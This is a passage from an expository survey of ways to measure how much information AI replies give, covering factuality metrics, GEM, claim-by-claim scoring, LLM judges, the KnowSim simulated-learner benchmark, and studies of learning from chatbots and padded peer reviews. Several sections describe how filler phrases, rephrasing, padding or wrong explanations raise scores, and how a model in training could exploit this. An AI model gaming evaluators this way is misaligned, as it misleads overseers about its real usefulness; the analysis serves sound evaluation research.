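Some automatic measures reward sentences that contain no facts. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six measures of whether a summary agrees with its source document. They replaced summaries with the fragment "the document discusses", or with a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document. On four measures, these phrases scored over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries. Adding them to a real summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors did. In one example, which the researchers chose because the increase was large, such a sentence raised the score of a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date from 0.33 to 0.76.

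The measure that resisted was GPT-4o mini, a general language model prompted to judge consistency. However, it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source document. When the document contradicted well-known facts, it rated a true but unsupported summary above a false but supported one in 3.1% of cases. When the document was accurate, it preferred the unsupported summary in only 0.2% of cases.

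Language models can also count facts directly. In *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026) simulated 18,000 conversations between a cook and an assistant, and had a model count the "nuggets" in the replies. A nugget is a small, useful piece of information that the utterance hasn't already given. On 158 recipe steps, the model's counts correlated with human counts (.70) almost as well as two human coders' counts correlated with each other (.73). Its average error of 0.8 nuggets is large when a typical step had about two, but it matters less in averages over thousands of conversations.

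Those averages show length growing faster than information. Simulated users who asked engaged, curious questions got replies that were 63% to 89% longer than those given to users who were as brief as possible, but contained only 21% to 38% more nuggets. Text after the first 50 to 100 words added little. A nugget doesn't have to be true or new to the cook to count.

### Subtracting what the prompt already said

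None of these measures subtracts what the user already said. A grader could do so by using an entailment check to remove every claim in the reply that follows from the user's message. Core could easily accommodate this, because its list of bleached statements can contain anything, including the claims in the prompt. The instructions that Jafari and colleagues give their judge would also work if the texts were changed, so that the judge decides whether a careful reader with only the user's message would be confident that a claim in the reply is true.

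Of the eight claims about cooking beans at altitude, the check should remove the two restatements, and Core's other rules should remove the truism and the repeated advice about soaking. That leaves the claims about the boiling point, the pressure cooker and soaking, plus the false claim about the flame. Precision falls from 88% to 75%, and three correct claims remain, the same number as in the count by hand.

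Even here, the check could miss a restatement such as "Your beans have taken longer to cook since the move", which combines the user's sentence about moving with the one about the beans. Core could miss it because it compares a claim with each statement separately. A strict judge might miss it too, because the user never explicitly said that the trouble began with the move.

Other errors would remove real contributions. A judge that relies on its own knowledge, as GPT-4o mini sometimes did, might decide that "2,000 metres above sea level" entails a boiling point of 93 °C and delete a fact the user lacked. If someone asks, "Is it safe to freeze cooked beans?", a careless judge could treat the question as a statement and delete the answer "Yes, it is safe." The check would also let a reply repeat a user's mistake without penalty, because it would remove the false claim before anyone verified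 it. A grader can avoid this by checking every claim first, then removing repeated claims only if they are true.

Even a perfect entailment check would give no credit for deduction. Suppose a user lists the times of twelve meetings and asks which ones overlap. The correct answer follows entirely from the message, so the check would not count it. The same is true of a sum, a logic puzzle or a mathematical proof from stated axioms. To credit these answers, the check would have to remove only what the user could see at a glance, which varies from one user to another.

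## Scoring a text by what it reveals about an independent reference

Fact-checking needs a trusted source, and for many requests there isn't one. A reader can't use an encyclopedia to check whether the experiments in a new paper are convincing. But two people who read the paper carefully will notice some of the same things, so a useful review should help predict what another reviewer wrote.

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a score for text. It builds on peer prediction, a 2005 method for paying people for opinions that nobody can verify. Each person's payment depends on how well their report predicts a colleague's. Earlier versions worked best with ratings and multiple-choice answers, because the scorer has to know how likely one report is given another. A language model can estimate this likelihood for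 whole paragraphs.

Their paper shows why such a score might be useful. A human reviewer of one paper objected that people already knew how to learn the functions in question, and cited a textbook exercise. GPT-4's review of the same paper praised its "valuable theoretical contribution" and suggested trying more complex architectures, advice that would apply to many papers.

### GEM

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, adapted the idea for grading language models. Their score is called GEM, for Generative Estimator for Mutual Information. If *x* is the response and *y* is an independent reference, then

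GEM(*x*, *y*) = log *p*(*y*|*x*) − log *p*(*y*)

A model computes the probability of the reference twice, once without the response and once after reading it. If the reference takes 200 bits to encode without the response and 170 bits with it, the response scores 30 bits. The reference only has to come from someone who did the same task separately, so it doesn't have to be an ideal answer.

The human-contribution ratio uses a similar subtraction, but it measures the surprisal of the response itself, so random letters look like a large contribution. GEM measures how much the response helps predict a separate reference text, so random letters score about zero. A response of "Sydney" makes a reference containing "Canberra" less likely, so it should score below zero.

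Two reviews can also resemble each other in tone or layout. To remove this resemblance, GPT-4o first rewrites both as short lines that begin "The reviewer appreciates", "criticizes", "questions" or "suggests". Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues tested the effect on about 180 instructor-graded student reviews of project proposals. Rewriting raised GEM's rank correlation with the grades from 0.30 to 0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Scores that GPT-4o assigned directly had a higher correlation, 0.54.

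The rewriting is a weak point. GPT-4o is instructed to leave out the paper's topics, methods and findings, so a precise objection to one experiment may become a general complaint. The result also depends on which model does the rewriting. When a Llama model replaced GPT-4o, the correlation fell to 0.27, and padding a review raised its score.

### Why rewording cannot raise the true score

Averaged over many pairs, GEM estimates the mutual information *I*(*X*;*Y*) between responses and references. Suppose an editor turns each response *X* into a new version *X*′ without seeing the reference or learning anything more about the task. The data-processing inequality states that

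*I*(*X*′;*Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*)

The proof takes two steps. The information that both versions together give about the reference can be split in either order:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) + *I*(*X*′;*Y*|*X*) = *I*(*X*′;*Y*) + *I*(*X*;*Y*|*X*′)

The second term on the left is zero, because a reader who has the original learns nothing more about the reference from a text made from it. The last term on the right cannot be negative. So the edited version carries at most as much information about the reference as the original, and polishing sentences, reordering them or adding stock phrases cannot raise the true score.

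The guarantee covers the true average, but a real scorer uses a model's estimates. If those estimates are never off by more than ε on average, editing can raise the expected score by up to 2ε, since the estimate may be ε too low for the original and ε too high for the edited version. Nobody knows how large ε is, and it could be largest for strange texts, so researchers still have to test whether edits raise the score.

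### Subtracting the abstract, and then the prompt

A review that merely summarises the paper also helps predict other reviews, because it reveals the topic. A variant called GEM-S therefore gives the model a synopsis *z*, such as the paper's abstract, in both calculations:

GEM-S(*x*, *y*, *z*) = log *p*(*y*|*x*, *z*) − log *p*(*y*|*z*)

GEM-S gives a response credit only for what the abstract didn't already reveal. To test this, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet write conference reviews from abstracts alone. GPT-4o, scoring directly, rated these 0.72 standard deviations above reviews by people who had the whole paper. GEM rated them 0.19 standard deviations below the human reviews, and GEM-S rated them 0.57 below.

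When models from 2023 and 2024 reviewed full papers, several of the larger ones beat the human average on GEM, and on GEM-S with the abstract as the synopsis. When the researchers added the strengths and weaknesses that each paper's authors had stated to the synopsis, the human reviewers came first. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the models, scored 25.8 on GEM, 11.5 on GEM-S with the abstract, and 5.9 with the longer synopsis. The models were probably repeating limitations the authors had already admitted, which human reviewers often don't write down.

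The same subtraction could be applied to an assistant by replacing the synopsis with the user's prompt. This is an inference from the method that the GEM experiments did not test. If a reply only restates the prompt, anyone who has the prompt learns nothing from it, so *p*(*y*|*x*, *z*) = *p*(*y*|*z*) and the score is log 1 = 0.

Suppose another cook, who hasn't seen the assistant's reply, answers the question about cooking beans at altitude with "Use a pressure cooker, and soak them overnight." Suppose also that this reference takes 60 bits to encode alone and 40 bits after the prompt.

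| Reply | Score without the prompt | Score given the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the prompt | 60 − 40 = 20 bits | 40 − 40 = 0 bits |
| Recommends a pressure cooker | 60 − 35 = 25 bits | 40 − 22 = 18 bits |
| Does both | 60 − 22 = 38 bits | 40 − 22 = 18 bits |

Without the prompt, the restatement scores nearly as well as the advice, and adding it to the advice gains 13 bits. Given the prompt, the restatement gains nothing. A real model might not give exactly zero, because repeated content can shift its probabilities a little.

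Unlike an abstract, which leaves out most of a paper, a prompt often contains everything both writers were told about the task. The theory assumes that the two texts are related only through their shared task, so once the whole task is known, neither text gives any further information about the other, and the true score is zero for every reply, including the good ones. In practice a good reply would still score above zero, because the scoring model can't infer from the prompt everything a knowledgeable person would write. Where it can infer the right answer, the Canberra problem returns and that answer scores almost zero. Ideally, then, the scoring model would have about as much knowledge as the user.

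*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) uses a form of information theory that counts only the information a given family of models can use. Under that definition, a list of overlapping meetings can be informative even though it follows from the prompt, if the scoring model couldn't have found the overlaps itself. The drawback is that the data-processing inequality no longer holds, since working something out from a text can make its information usable.

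REV scores an explanation of an answer by what it adds to a baseline sentence that just joins the question to the answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator". An explanation that adds nothing scores zero. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this baseline already contains the answer, which leaves little for a good explanation to add. On a set of true-or-false questions, REV scored a bare statement of the answer at 0.147 and a human-compiled list of relevant facts at −0.038. A score that conditions on a prompt should therefore include what the user wrote and nothing from the answer.

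### Asking whether two texts share a source

GEM needs a model's probabilities, which some companies don't expose. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replaced them with a yes-or-no question. A model sees two responses and decides whether they are about the same source. The score is the share of matched pairs it recognises, plus the share of mismatched pairs it rejects, minus 1. A model that recognises 80% of matched pairs and rejects 90% of mismatched pairs scores 0.7, and a model that guesses scores 0.

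The wording of the question mattered a great deal. Robertson and Koyejo compared faithful responses with ones from models they had told to distort the content or make little effort. When GPT-4o mini had to say which of two peer reviews was better, without seeing the paper, it favoured the distorted or low-effort ones by 1.69 standard deviations. When the same model had to say whether two reviews shared a source, the faithful ones scored 1.82 standard deviations higher. These are differences between groups, however, and for individual peer reviews the method was barely better than chance, scoring 0.54 where guessing would score 0.5.

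Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, made the question more specific. Their metric splits the reference into atomic claims, and a model decides whether the response supports each one. It does the same with references from unrelated tasks, which serve as a control. After some algebra, the score comes to

(share of the matched reference's claims supported) − (share of the unrelated references' claims supported)

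Suppose the other cook's answer makes five claims and the assistant's reply supports three of them, or 60%. The unrelated references are answers to other household questions, and the reply supports 5% of their claims, because one of them also says that cooking times vary. The score is the difference, 0.55. A reply of truisms would score near zero, because it would support a few claims in every reference, matched or not.

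### The 2026 test

*Scoring Rules!* also compares the main ways of scoring a response against a reference. It uses seven datasets: three of peer reviews, two of summaries and two of answers to questions. Four of the datasets include human ratings. The researchers altered the responses in two ways and measured how the scores changed.

Degradations remove or corrupt content. One deletes every second sentence, and another does the same but then has a model fill the gaps without adding real information. Others shorten the text to about a tenth of its length, reverse its verdict, or replace it with a response to a different task. A final one, the surface report, replaces it with a fluent new response that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from only a paper's abstract, a news story's headline and opening paragraph, or the question. A metric misses a degradation if its average score doesn't fall significantly.

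Manipulations change the text without adding content. In some, a model rephrases the text or makes its claims more favourable, less favourable, more hedged or more extreme. In others, the researchers add the same empty sentences to every response. A metric fails a manipulation test if its average score rises significantly. Not every alteration suits every dataset, so the researchers ran 37 degradation tests and 30 manipulation tests.

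| Scorer | Rank correlation with human ratings | Degradations missed, of 37 | Manipulations that fooled it, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini as judge | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.32 to 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |
| GEM | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| Same-source question | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
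| Claim-by-claim metric | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

On each of the four rated datasets, an LLM judge agreed best with human raters. The LLM judges were also by far the easiest to fool. No manipulation fooled the claim-by-claim metric, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 for its checking, but 20 fooled Haiku 4.5 when it judged responses directly. Since the model was the same, the difference comes from the question it had to answer.

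A zero in the last column doesn't by itself show that a metric resists manipulation. A metric passes a manipulation test whenever its score doesn't rise detectably, so one that hardly responds to anything will pass every test. The same-source question passed all 30 tests but missed 15 of the 37 degradations, which suggests that it was partly insensitive. The evidence for the claim-by-claim metric is stronger because it also detected 34 of the degradations.

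### What the judges rewarded

The judges were more vulnerable to rewriting than to padding. The empty sentences significantly raised scores in 7 of 28 tests across the four judges, and sometimes lowered them. Rephrasing significantly raised scores in 22 of 28 tests, making the claims more extreme did so in 19 of 20, and making them more hedged did so in all 20. Since opposite changes in confidence both raised scores, the judges may simply have favored prose that a language model had rewritten. Some of this could be reasonable, because a clearer review is easier to use even if it makes the same points. Whether a judge should reward that depends on what the score is for.

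Formatting has a similar effect. *Judging the Judges* gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown, the markup behind headings, bold text and bullet points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference for markdown, at 0.76 on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 means always choosing it. GPT-4o had the weakest, at 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time, while the four models other than GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. All five models could still recognise missing content, choosing a complete answer over a cut-off version of it at least 88% of the time. Judges that also handle images seem to be swayed by length too. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that a wordier version of the same answer swayed them more easily than the order of the answers did.

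The judges in *Scoring Rules!* also rewarded some of the surface reports. On medical questions, answers that Haiku 4.5 wrote from the question alone scored 1.18 standard deviations above the originals with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, 1.01 with GPT-5 mini, and 1.21 with Haiku itself. On a set of general questions that call for long answers, the increase with Sonnet was 0.69. The metrics based on mutual information never significantly rewarded a surface report, but they often failed to penalise one. All three of the claim-by-claim metric's misses were failures to penalise a surface report.

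But the judges may have been right about the medical answers. The originals in that dataset came from automatic systems, and most people give an assistant only a question anyway. Haiku may have known enough to write a better answer. The case against the judges is stronger where the writer lacked the material, and there the results are mixed. Sonnet rated news summaries written from the opening paragraph 0.28 above the originals. When reviews were written from the abstract, it scored those of 2026 conference papers about the same as real reviews and those of student projects 1.65 lower than real ones.

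### Costs of relying on a reference

The claim-by-claim metric's correlations with human ratings, 0.20 to 0.47, are too low for grading individual answers reliably. Human ratings are also an imperfect standard, since padding a review can raise its rating. But for student reviews in one of the two graded sets, the metric's correlation was only 0.20, while the best judge reached 0.54. The researchers attribute some of this to random variation in how the model splits the references and checks the claims, and suggest repeating each step and averaging the results.

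A larger limitation is that the score only measures overlap with the reference. Suppose the assistant correctly says that salt in the soaking water helps soften the beans, and the other cook doesn't mention salt. The advice adds nothing to the score, although it may be the one thing the user couldn't have found elsewhere. The false claim about turning up the flame doesn't lower the score, because the other cook doesn't mention that either. If the other cook made the same claim, it would even raise the score. Adding more references would help the salt advice get credit, but it wouldn't stop a common mistake from getting credit too.

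The claim-by-claim metric also doesn't exclude information already in the prompt. If the other cook begins by saying that beans cook slowly at altitude, an assistant that says the same gets credit for it, even though the claim follows from the prompt. The unrelated references don't cancel this out because they aren't about beans. A grader could first delete every claim in the reference that follows from the prompt, using the same entailment check that removes restatements from a reply.

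The references must also contain something original. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues warn that their score could unfairly rank GPT-4o first if every reviewer submitted a review written by GPT-4o. Assistant responses raise a similar concern because the cheapest way to get a second answer to a user's question is from another language model. Two models trained on similar text are likely to share stock phrases and stock advice, and the score would count these as information. Human references avoid this problem, but someone has to write one for every prompt.

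Finally, every manipulation in these tests was fixed in advance, whereas a model in training would try many and keep whatever raised its score. Robertson and Koyejo describe an obvious one: adding as much detail from the source as possible, useful or not, so that some of it might match the reference. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule out a higher score here, because the model is taking more information from the source instead of rewording what it already has. The claim-by-claim metric has no penalty for length, so a reply that listed every known way to soften a bean would probably score very well.

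## Measuring what users at different levels learn

A reply that lists every known way to soften a bean could closely match an independent reference and still be of little use to its reader. A beginner might not be able to take it all in, and a trained cook might already know it. The measures described so far don't account for these differences between readers, because they compare a reply with the prompt, the conversation or another text. *KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the reader's knowledge as the baseline.

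Researchers can't directly observe what a real person knows, so Lee and colleagues simulate users and decide in advance what each one knows. A language model writes each user's messages to the assistant, and a program updates the user's knowledge after each reply.

### How a simulated user learns

For each question, GPT-5.2 breaks a reference answer into roughly 10 to 30 concepts and links each one to its prerequisite concepts. The simulated user is in one of four states for each concept: unaware (0), struggling (1), partial understanding (2) or knows well (3). A novice starts out unaware of half the concepts and knows 10% of them well. An advanced user starts out knowing 80% well and is unaware of none.

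After each reply, a language model judges how well the assistant taught each concept, and fixed rules update the user's state:

- A concept moves up one state if the reply explains it properly, for example with a derivation or a worked example.
- If the reply only names a concept or explains it poorly, the concept can move from unaware to struggling but no further.
- A user can reach partial understanding of a concept only after at least partly understanding all its prerequisites, and can know it well only after knowing all of them well.
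- No concept ever moves down.

The simulator also limits how much a user can absorb in one turn. Each concept that comes up adds to the user's load, from 0.35 for one the user knows well to 1.75 for one the user is unaware of. The user's own attempts at reasoning add more. Capacity is 0.55 times the number of concepts in the graph, rounded, with a minimum of 2. If the load *L* exceeds the capacity *τ*, each concept that should have moved up gains only part of a step:

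fraction of a step = 1 / (1 + ((*L* − *τ*)/*τ*)²)

These fractions carry over to later turns until they make a whole step.

Lee and colleagues compute three scores from this record. Knowledge Gain is the total number of steps the user's concepts moved up during the conversation. Cognitive Overload is the load divided by the capacity, capped at 1 for each turn and averaged over the conversation. Delivery Calibration measures how well the explanations matched what the user was ready to learn. If *P* is the share of explained concepts that the user absorbed, and *R* is the share of learnable concepts that the user absorbed, then

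Delivery Calibration = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

A concept is learnable if the user doesn't yet know it well but at least partly understands its prerequisites.

### One reply and two readers

Suppose the question about cooking beans at altitude involves only four concepts, and the assistant explains all four properly in one reply. The table shows what a novice and an expert know before reading it. The numbers in brackets are the load each concept adds.

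| Concept | Prerequisites | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beans soften faster in hotter water. | None | Partial (0.70) | Knows well (0.35) |
| Air pressure is lower at altitude. | None | Struggling (1.00) | Knows well (0.35) |
| Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower. | Air pressure | Unaware (1.75) | Knows well (0.35) |
| A pressure cooker raises the boiling point, so beans cook sooner. | Hotter water, boiling point | Unaware (1.75) | Partial (0.70) |

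The expert's load is 1.75, below the capacity of 2, so she absorbs the explanation of the pressure cooker and her Knowledge Gain is 1. That concept was one of the four explained (*P* = 0.25) and the only one she had left to learn (*R* = 1), so her Delivery Calibration is 0.40. Her Cognitive Overload is 0.88.

The novice's load is 5.20. Each concept gains 0.28 of a step, so none of them changes state. His Knowledge Gain and Delivery Calibration are both 0, and his Cognitive Overload is 1. Gorle and colleagues compute information gain per turn from a transcript, so it would be the same for both readers.

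A shorter reply would teach the novice more. If the assistant explained only the effect of hotter water and the fall in air pressure, the load would be 1.70, and both concepts would move up. His Knowledge Gain would be 2 and his Delivery Calibration 1. Giving the long reply four times would also work, because each time adds 0.28 of a step, for a total of 1.12. Repetition can therefore teach a simulated novice, even though it adds nothing to a count of new claims.

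### Comparing simulated users with real ones

To test the simulator, Lee and colleagues collected 705 conversations between people and AI assistants. They used a ten-question test to sort the participants into novice, intermediate and advanced users. Each participant had three conversations, either about competition mathematics or questions from professional fields such as education and psychology. Afterwards, participants rated each conversation out of ten for overall quality, how well the explanations suited their level, and how much it overloaded them.

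The mathematics participants also took a test before and after each conversation. Their measured gain is the share of the available improvement that they achieved:

gain = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

Some participants compared three models, and others compared three strategies applied to the same model. The comprehensive assistant explained each idea with its background and connections, in up to ten sentences. The adaptive assistant judged the user's level from each message and taught about one idea at a time. The Socratic assistant mostly asked questions, in two or three short sentences.

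For each pair of models or strategies, Lee and colleagues checked whether the simulated users' scores differed in the same direction as those of real users at the same level. They left out pairs on which the real users barely differed. The directions matched in 27 of 37 comparisons for mathematics (73%) and 26 of 35 for the professional questions (74%), where guessing would match half. They matched much more often for novices (23 of 25) than for intermediate and advanced users together (30 of 47). For advanced users on professional questions, the match rate was 62%.

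The totals make this evidence look stronger than it is. Most of the comparisons use ratings, not test scores. They also overlap, because if people prefer one assistant to a second and the second to a third, the comparison between the first and third is nearly settled. Tracking what users learn barely improved the predictions of overall quality. KnowSim matched people in 17 of the 22 comparisons of overall quality, while a simpler simulator that never updated the user's knowledge matched them in 16.

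Simulated users are also more thorough than real users. In mathematics conversations, they engaged with 71% to 78% of the concepts, compared with 48% to 56% for real users, who skipped concepts they found irrelevant. Knowledge Gain can therefore include material that a real user would skip.

The mathematics tests show that ratings are a poor guide to learning. The table gives the average measured gain and the average quality rating out of ten.

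| Level | Gain, strategy study | Rating, strategy study | Gain, model study | Rating, model study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 12% | 4.15 | 2% | 5.83 |
| Intermediate | 10% | 5.26 | 17% | 6.22 |
| Advanced | 4% | 6.05 | −15% | 7.05 |

Advanced users gave the highest ratings and learned the least, partly because they had little left to learn. Gain is measured relative to the marks still available, so someone one mark short of the maximum who then loses a mark has a gain of −100%. Across all participants, the rank correlation between gain and rating was −0.27. Differences between levels don't fully explain this, because the correlation was −0.36 among intermediate users, though it was close to zero among advanced users.

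These averages combine the comprehensive, adaptive and Socratic strategies, so they don't show which one people learned the most from or rated highest. Lee and colleagues do report that the top-ranked strategy changed with the user's level.

### Nine models in August 2026

Lee and colleagues then ran nine models through the simulator, using 60 questions and users at all three levels. These are the results for six of them.

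| Model | Knowledge Gain, novices | Cognitive Overload, novices | LLM rating, novices | Knowledge Gain, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 15.5 | 0.945 | 6.50 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 15.1 | 0.936 | 6.83 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.9 | 0.940 | 5.24 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 0.882 | 7.80 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2 | 0.875 | 8.39 | 0.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.8 | 0.927 | 4.58 | 0.3 |

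DeepSeek V4 taught simulated novices about 17% more than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but its rating was almost two points lower. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the simulated conversations. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between novices' Knowledge Gain and the ratings was only 0.17. The ratings correlated more strongly with low overload (0.62).

The differences for advanced users are too small to mean much. The simulator ends the conversation once a user knows 80% of the concepts well, which it treats as mastery of the topic. Since advanced users start at about 80%, many of them have almost nothing left to learn before reaching that threshold. Overload scores were also unexpectedly higher for advanced users (0.87 to 0.91) than for intermediate users (0.75 to 0.84), although familiar concepts add the least load. This may be because the formula also counts the user's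 own reasoning as load.

Lee and colleagues sorted every concept the assistants explained by outcome. Of those explained to novices, 37% were out of reach because the user lacked the prerequisites. Another 28% were lost to overload, though partial progress on these can carry over to a later turn. The user's understanding moved up for only 11%.

For advanced users, 89% of the explained concepts were redundant and 3% moved up, but about 80% would have been redundant even if an assistant had picked concepts at random. The novice figures are better evidence of a fault in the models, because an assistant can avoid much of the waste with novices by explaining prerequisites first and covering less in each reply.

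### Credit for false explanations

The simulator withholds credit for a false explanation but never subtracts any. It rates an explanation with a factual error as poor, and a poor explanation can still move a concept from unaware to struggling.

Suppose one of the concepts in the beans question is that boiling water gets no hotter over a bigger flame, and the user has never thought about it. An assistant that says the water does get hotter earns one point of Knowledge Gain, one more than an assistant that doesn't mention the subject. A real user who believed the false claim would be worse off than before, but none of the four states represents a false belief.

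These points can add up. In a graph of 20 concepts, a novice starts out unaware of ten, so an assistant that explained all ten wrongly, a few at a time, could score 10 points. The best model averaged only 15.5. The assistant would score higher still if the language model judging the explanations missed some errors.

Knowledge Gain therefore needs a separate measure of accuracy. This matters more if developers use the simulator in training, as Lee and colleagues suggest they could, because a wrong guess about an unfamiliar concept would often score better than saying nothing. Tests of real people don't have this problem, since someone who forms a false belief can do worse on the second test.

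### Learning from chatbots and from web search

Most experiments on what people learn from chatbots compare them with web search. An early one, *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), randomly assigned 91 university students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen with either Google or ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The ChatGPT group reported less mental effort but explored the subject in less depth.

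In 2025, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun reached a similar conclusion in *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, based on seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. In one experiment, 1,104 people used ChatGPT or Google to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. In another, 1,979 people all received the same information, either as a ChatGPT-style summary or as a set of linked websites. Across the experiments, people who read summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. Their advice was shorter and more alike.

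The experiment with identical information is a problem for any measure based only on a text's content, because the summary and the websites would score about the same even if readers learned less from the summary. But the advice participants wrote is an indirect measure of what they knew. Those who used summaries also put less thought into writing it, so some may have known more than they wrote down. With samples this large, even a small difference would be statistically detectable.

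*Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026) found no such difference. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned 194 people to a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, and gave each person one of four familiar debates, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants listed arguments for and against before and after using the tool. Chatbot users added 2.77 new arguments on average and search users 2.58, an effect size of *f* = 0.04, where 0.25 is a moderate effect. Critical reasoning scores were 2.82 out of 4 for chatbot users and 2.85 for search users (*f* = 0.02). The researchers planned the study to detect moderate effects, so it could have missed a small one.

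Chatbot users spent an average of 479 seconds, compared with 329 for search users. This is roughly 173 seconds per new argument with the chatbot and 128 with search. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may have found the chatbot more engaging, or may have had to read through long replies. The extra time might also explain why these chatbot users did as well as search users, while chatbot users in Melumad and Yun's experiments spent less time and did worse.

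An argument counted as new if the participant hadn't listed it before using the tool. Participants may have already known some of these arguments but not thought of them, as with the physics teacher and the pressure cooker. Most participants didn't repeat their earlier arguments in the second list, which suggests that they were trying to add to the first. The study had no group that worked without a tool, so it is hard to say how many of the two or three new arguments came from the chatbot or the search results.

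In a smaller study, *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025), 20 students each learned about the internet and the power grid, one topic with ChatGPT and the other with Google, and wrote essays before and after. It concludes that using a language model can seem a richer experience without yet leading to better learning. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* (2025) reports a sharper contrast. Undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more engagement but did worse on a test than a group that used traditional study methods.

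Chatbots look better in trials that build them into a course. A 2026 meta-analysis, *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, combined 12 trials of personalised learning aids that use language models, with 955 students. Students with the aids scored about half a standard deviation higher on theoretical knowledge than the control groups (0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.94). The meta-analysis rates the certainty of this result as very low. Results varied so much between trials that the prediction interval for a new trial runs from −0.81 to 1.88, which includes both a large harm and a very large benefit.

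## Padded reviews and decorated explanations

In the KnowSim study, people who gave an AI tutor high ratings tended to learn less from it. But the tutors differed in what they taught as well as in how they wrote, so those ratings don't measure the effect of wording alone. Measuring that requires an experiment that keeps the content the same and changes only the wording.

### Ten reviews at nearly three times the length

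Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, ran an experiment with padded reviews at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. They took one review of each of ten submitted papers and lengthened it by hand without adding criticism or advice. They turned section headings into opening sentences, repeated the summary under strengths and weaknesses, wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions, and copied in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

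The 458 evaluators had all served at the conference, 334 as reviewers and 124 as meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviews of many papers. Each scored one review of a paper close to their own field and was randomly assigned the short or the long version. None had seen the original, and Goldberg and colleagues didn't tell them that the experiment was about length.

On a 7-point scale, the short reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29. A randomly chosen score for the padded version of a review beats a randomly chosen score for the short version 64% of the time, counting a tie as half a win (95% confidence interval 60% to 69%). Evaluators also rated their agreement with four statements about the review on a 5-point scale.

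| Score | Evaluators | Gain from padding | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (7 points) | All 458 | 0.56 | < 0.0001 |
| Overall quality (7 points) | 334 reviewers | 0.58 | < 0.0001 |
| Overall quality (7 points) | 124 meta-reviewers | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Covers all required aspects (5 points) | All 458 | 0.83 | < 0.0001 |
| Gives constructive feedback (5 points) | All 458 | 0.37 | 0.001 |
| Supports its evaluations (5 points) | All 458 | 0.31 | 0.001 |
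| Understands the paper (5 points) | All 458 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Coverage rose the most, perhaps because a review with plenty of text in every box looks complete. Evaluators might also have mistaken a copied abstract for understanding. The higher score for well-supported evaluations is harder to excuse, since the padding contained no evidence for any of them. The padding seems to have improved the evaluators' general impression of the review, which then affected their answers to specific questions.

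The gain was smaller among meta-reviewers, but there were too few of them to show that experience helps.

When authors at the same conference rated reviews of their own papers, they scored reviews that recommended acceptance 1.41 points higher than reviews of similar length and quality that recommended rejection. Padding raised scores by about 40% as much.

Evaluators also respond to substance. Goldberg and colleagues cite an older study in which journal editors rated reviews of a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. The editors tended to give reviews higher ratings when the reviewers had found more of the flaws. Outside experiments, longer reviews may also be better on average, because a reviewer with more to say needs more words. If so, length is a reasonable clue to quality, but anybody can fake it. *Scoring Rules!* found that LLM judges reward padding less consistently.

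The trial used only ten reviews, so its result depends heavily on how those ten were padded. The evaluators were volunteers whose scores had no consequences, and they might have read more carefully if they had been choosing who should get an award. Each evaluator also saw only one version, so none could compare the padded version with the concise one.

### Restatements with a brain scan attached

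The padded reviews still contained everything useful in the originals. An earlier series of experiments included some texts with no useful content.

Deena Skolnick Weisberg and four other psychologists published the first of these in 2008. They described 18 findings from psychology and wrote four explanations of each, either good or circular, and either with or without irrelevant neuroscience. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) reproduce one set in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. It concerns the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation is that people have trouble taking another person's point of view and so project their own knowledge onto others. The circular one is that people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves, which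 restates the finding because the finding already describes those mistakes.

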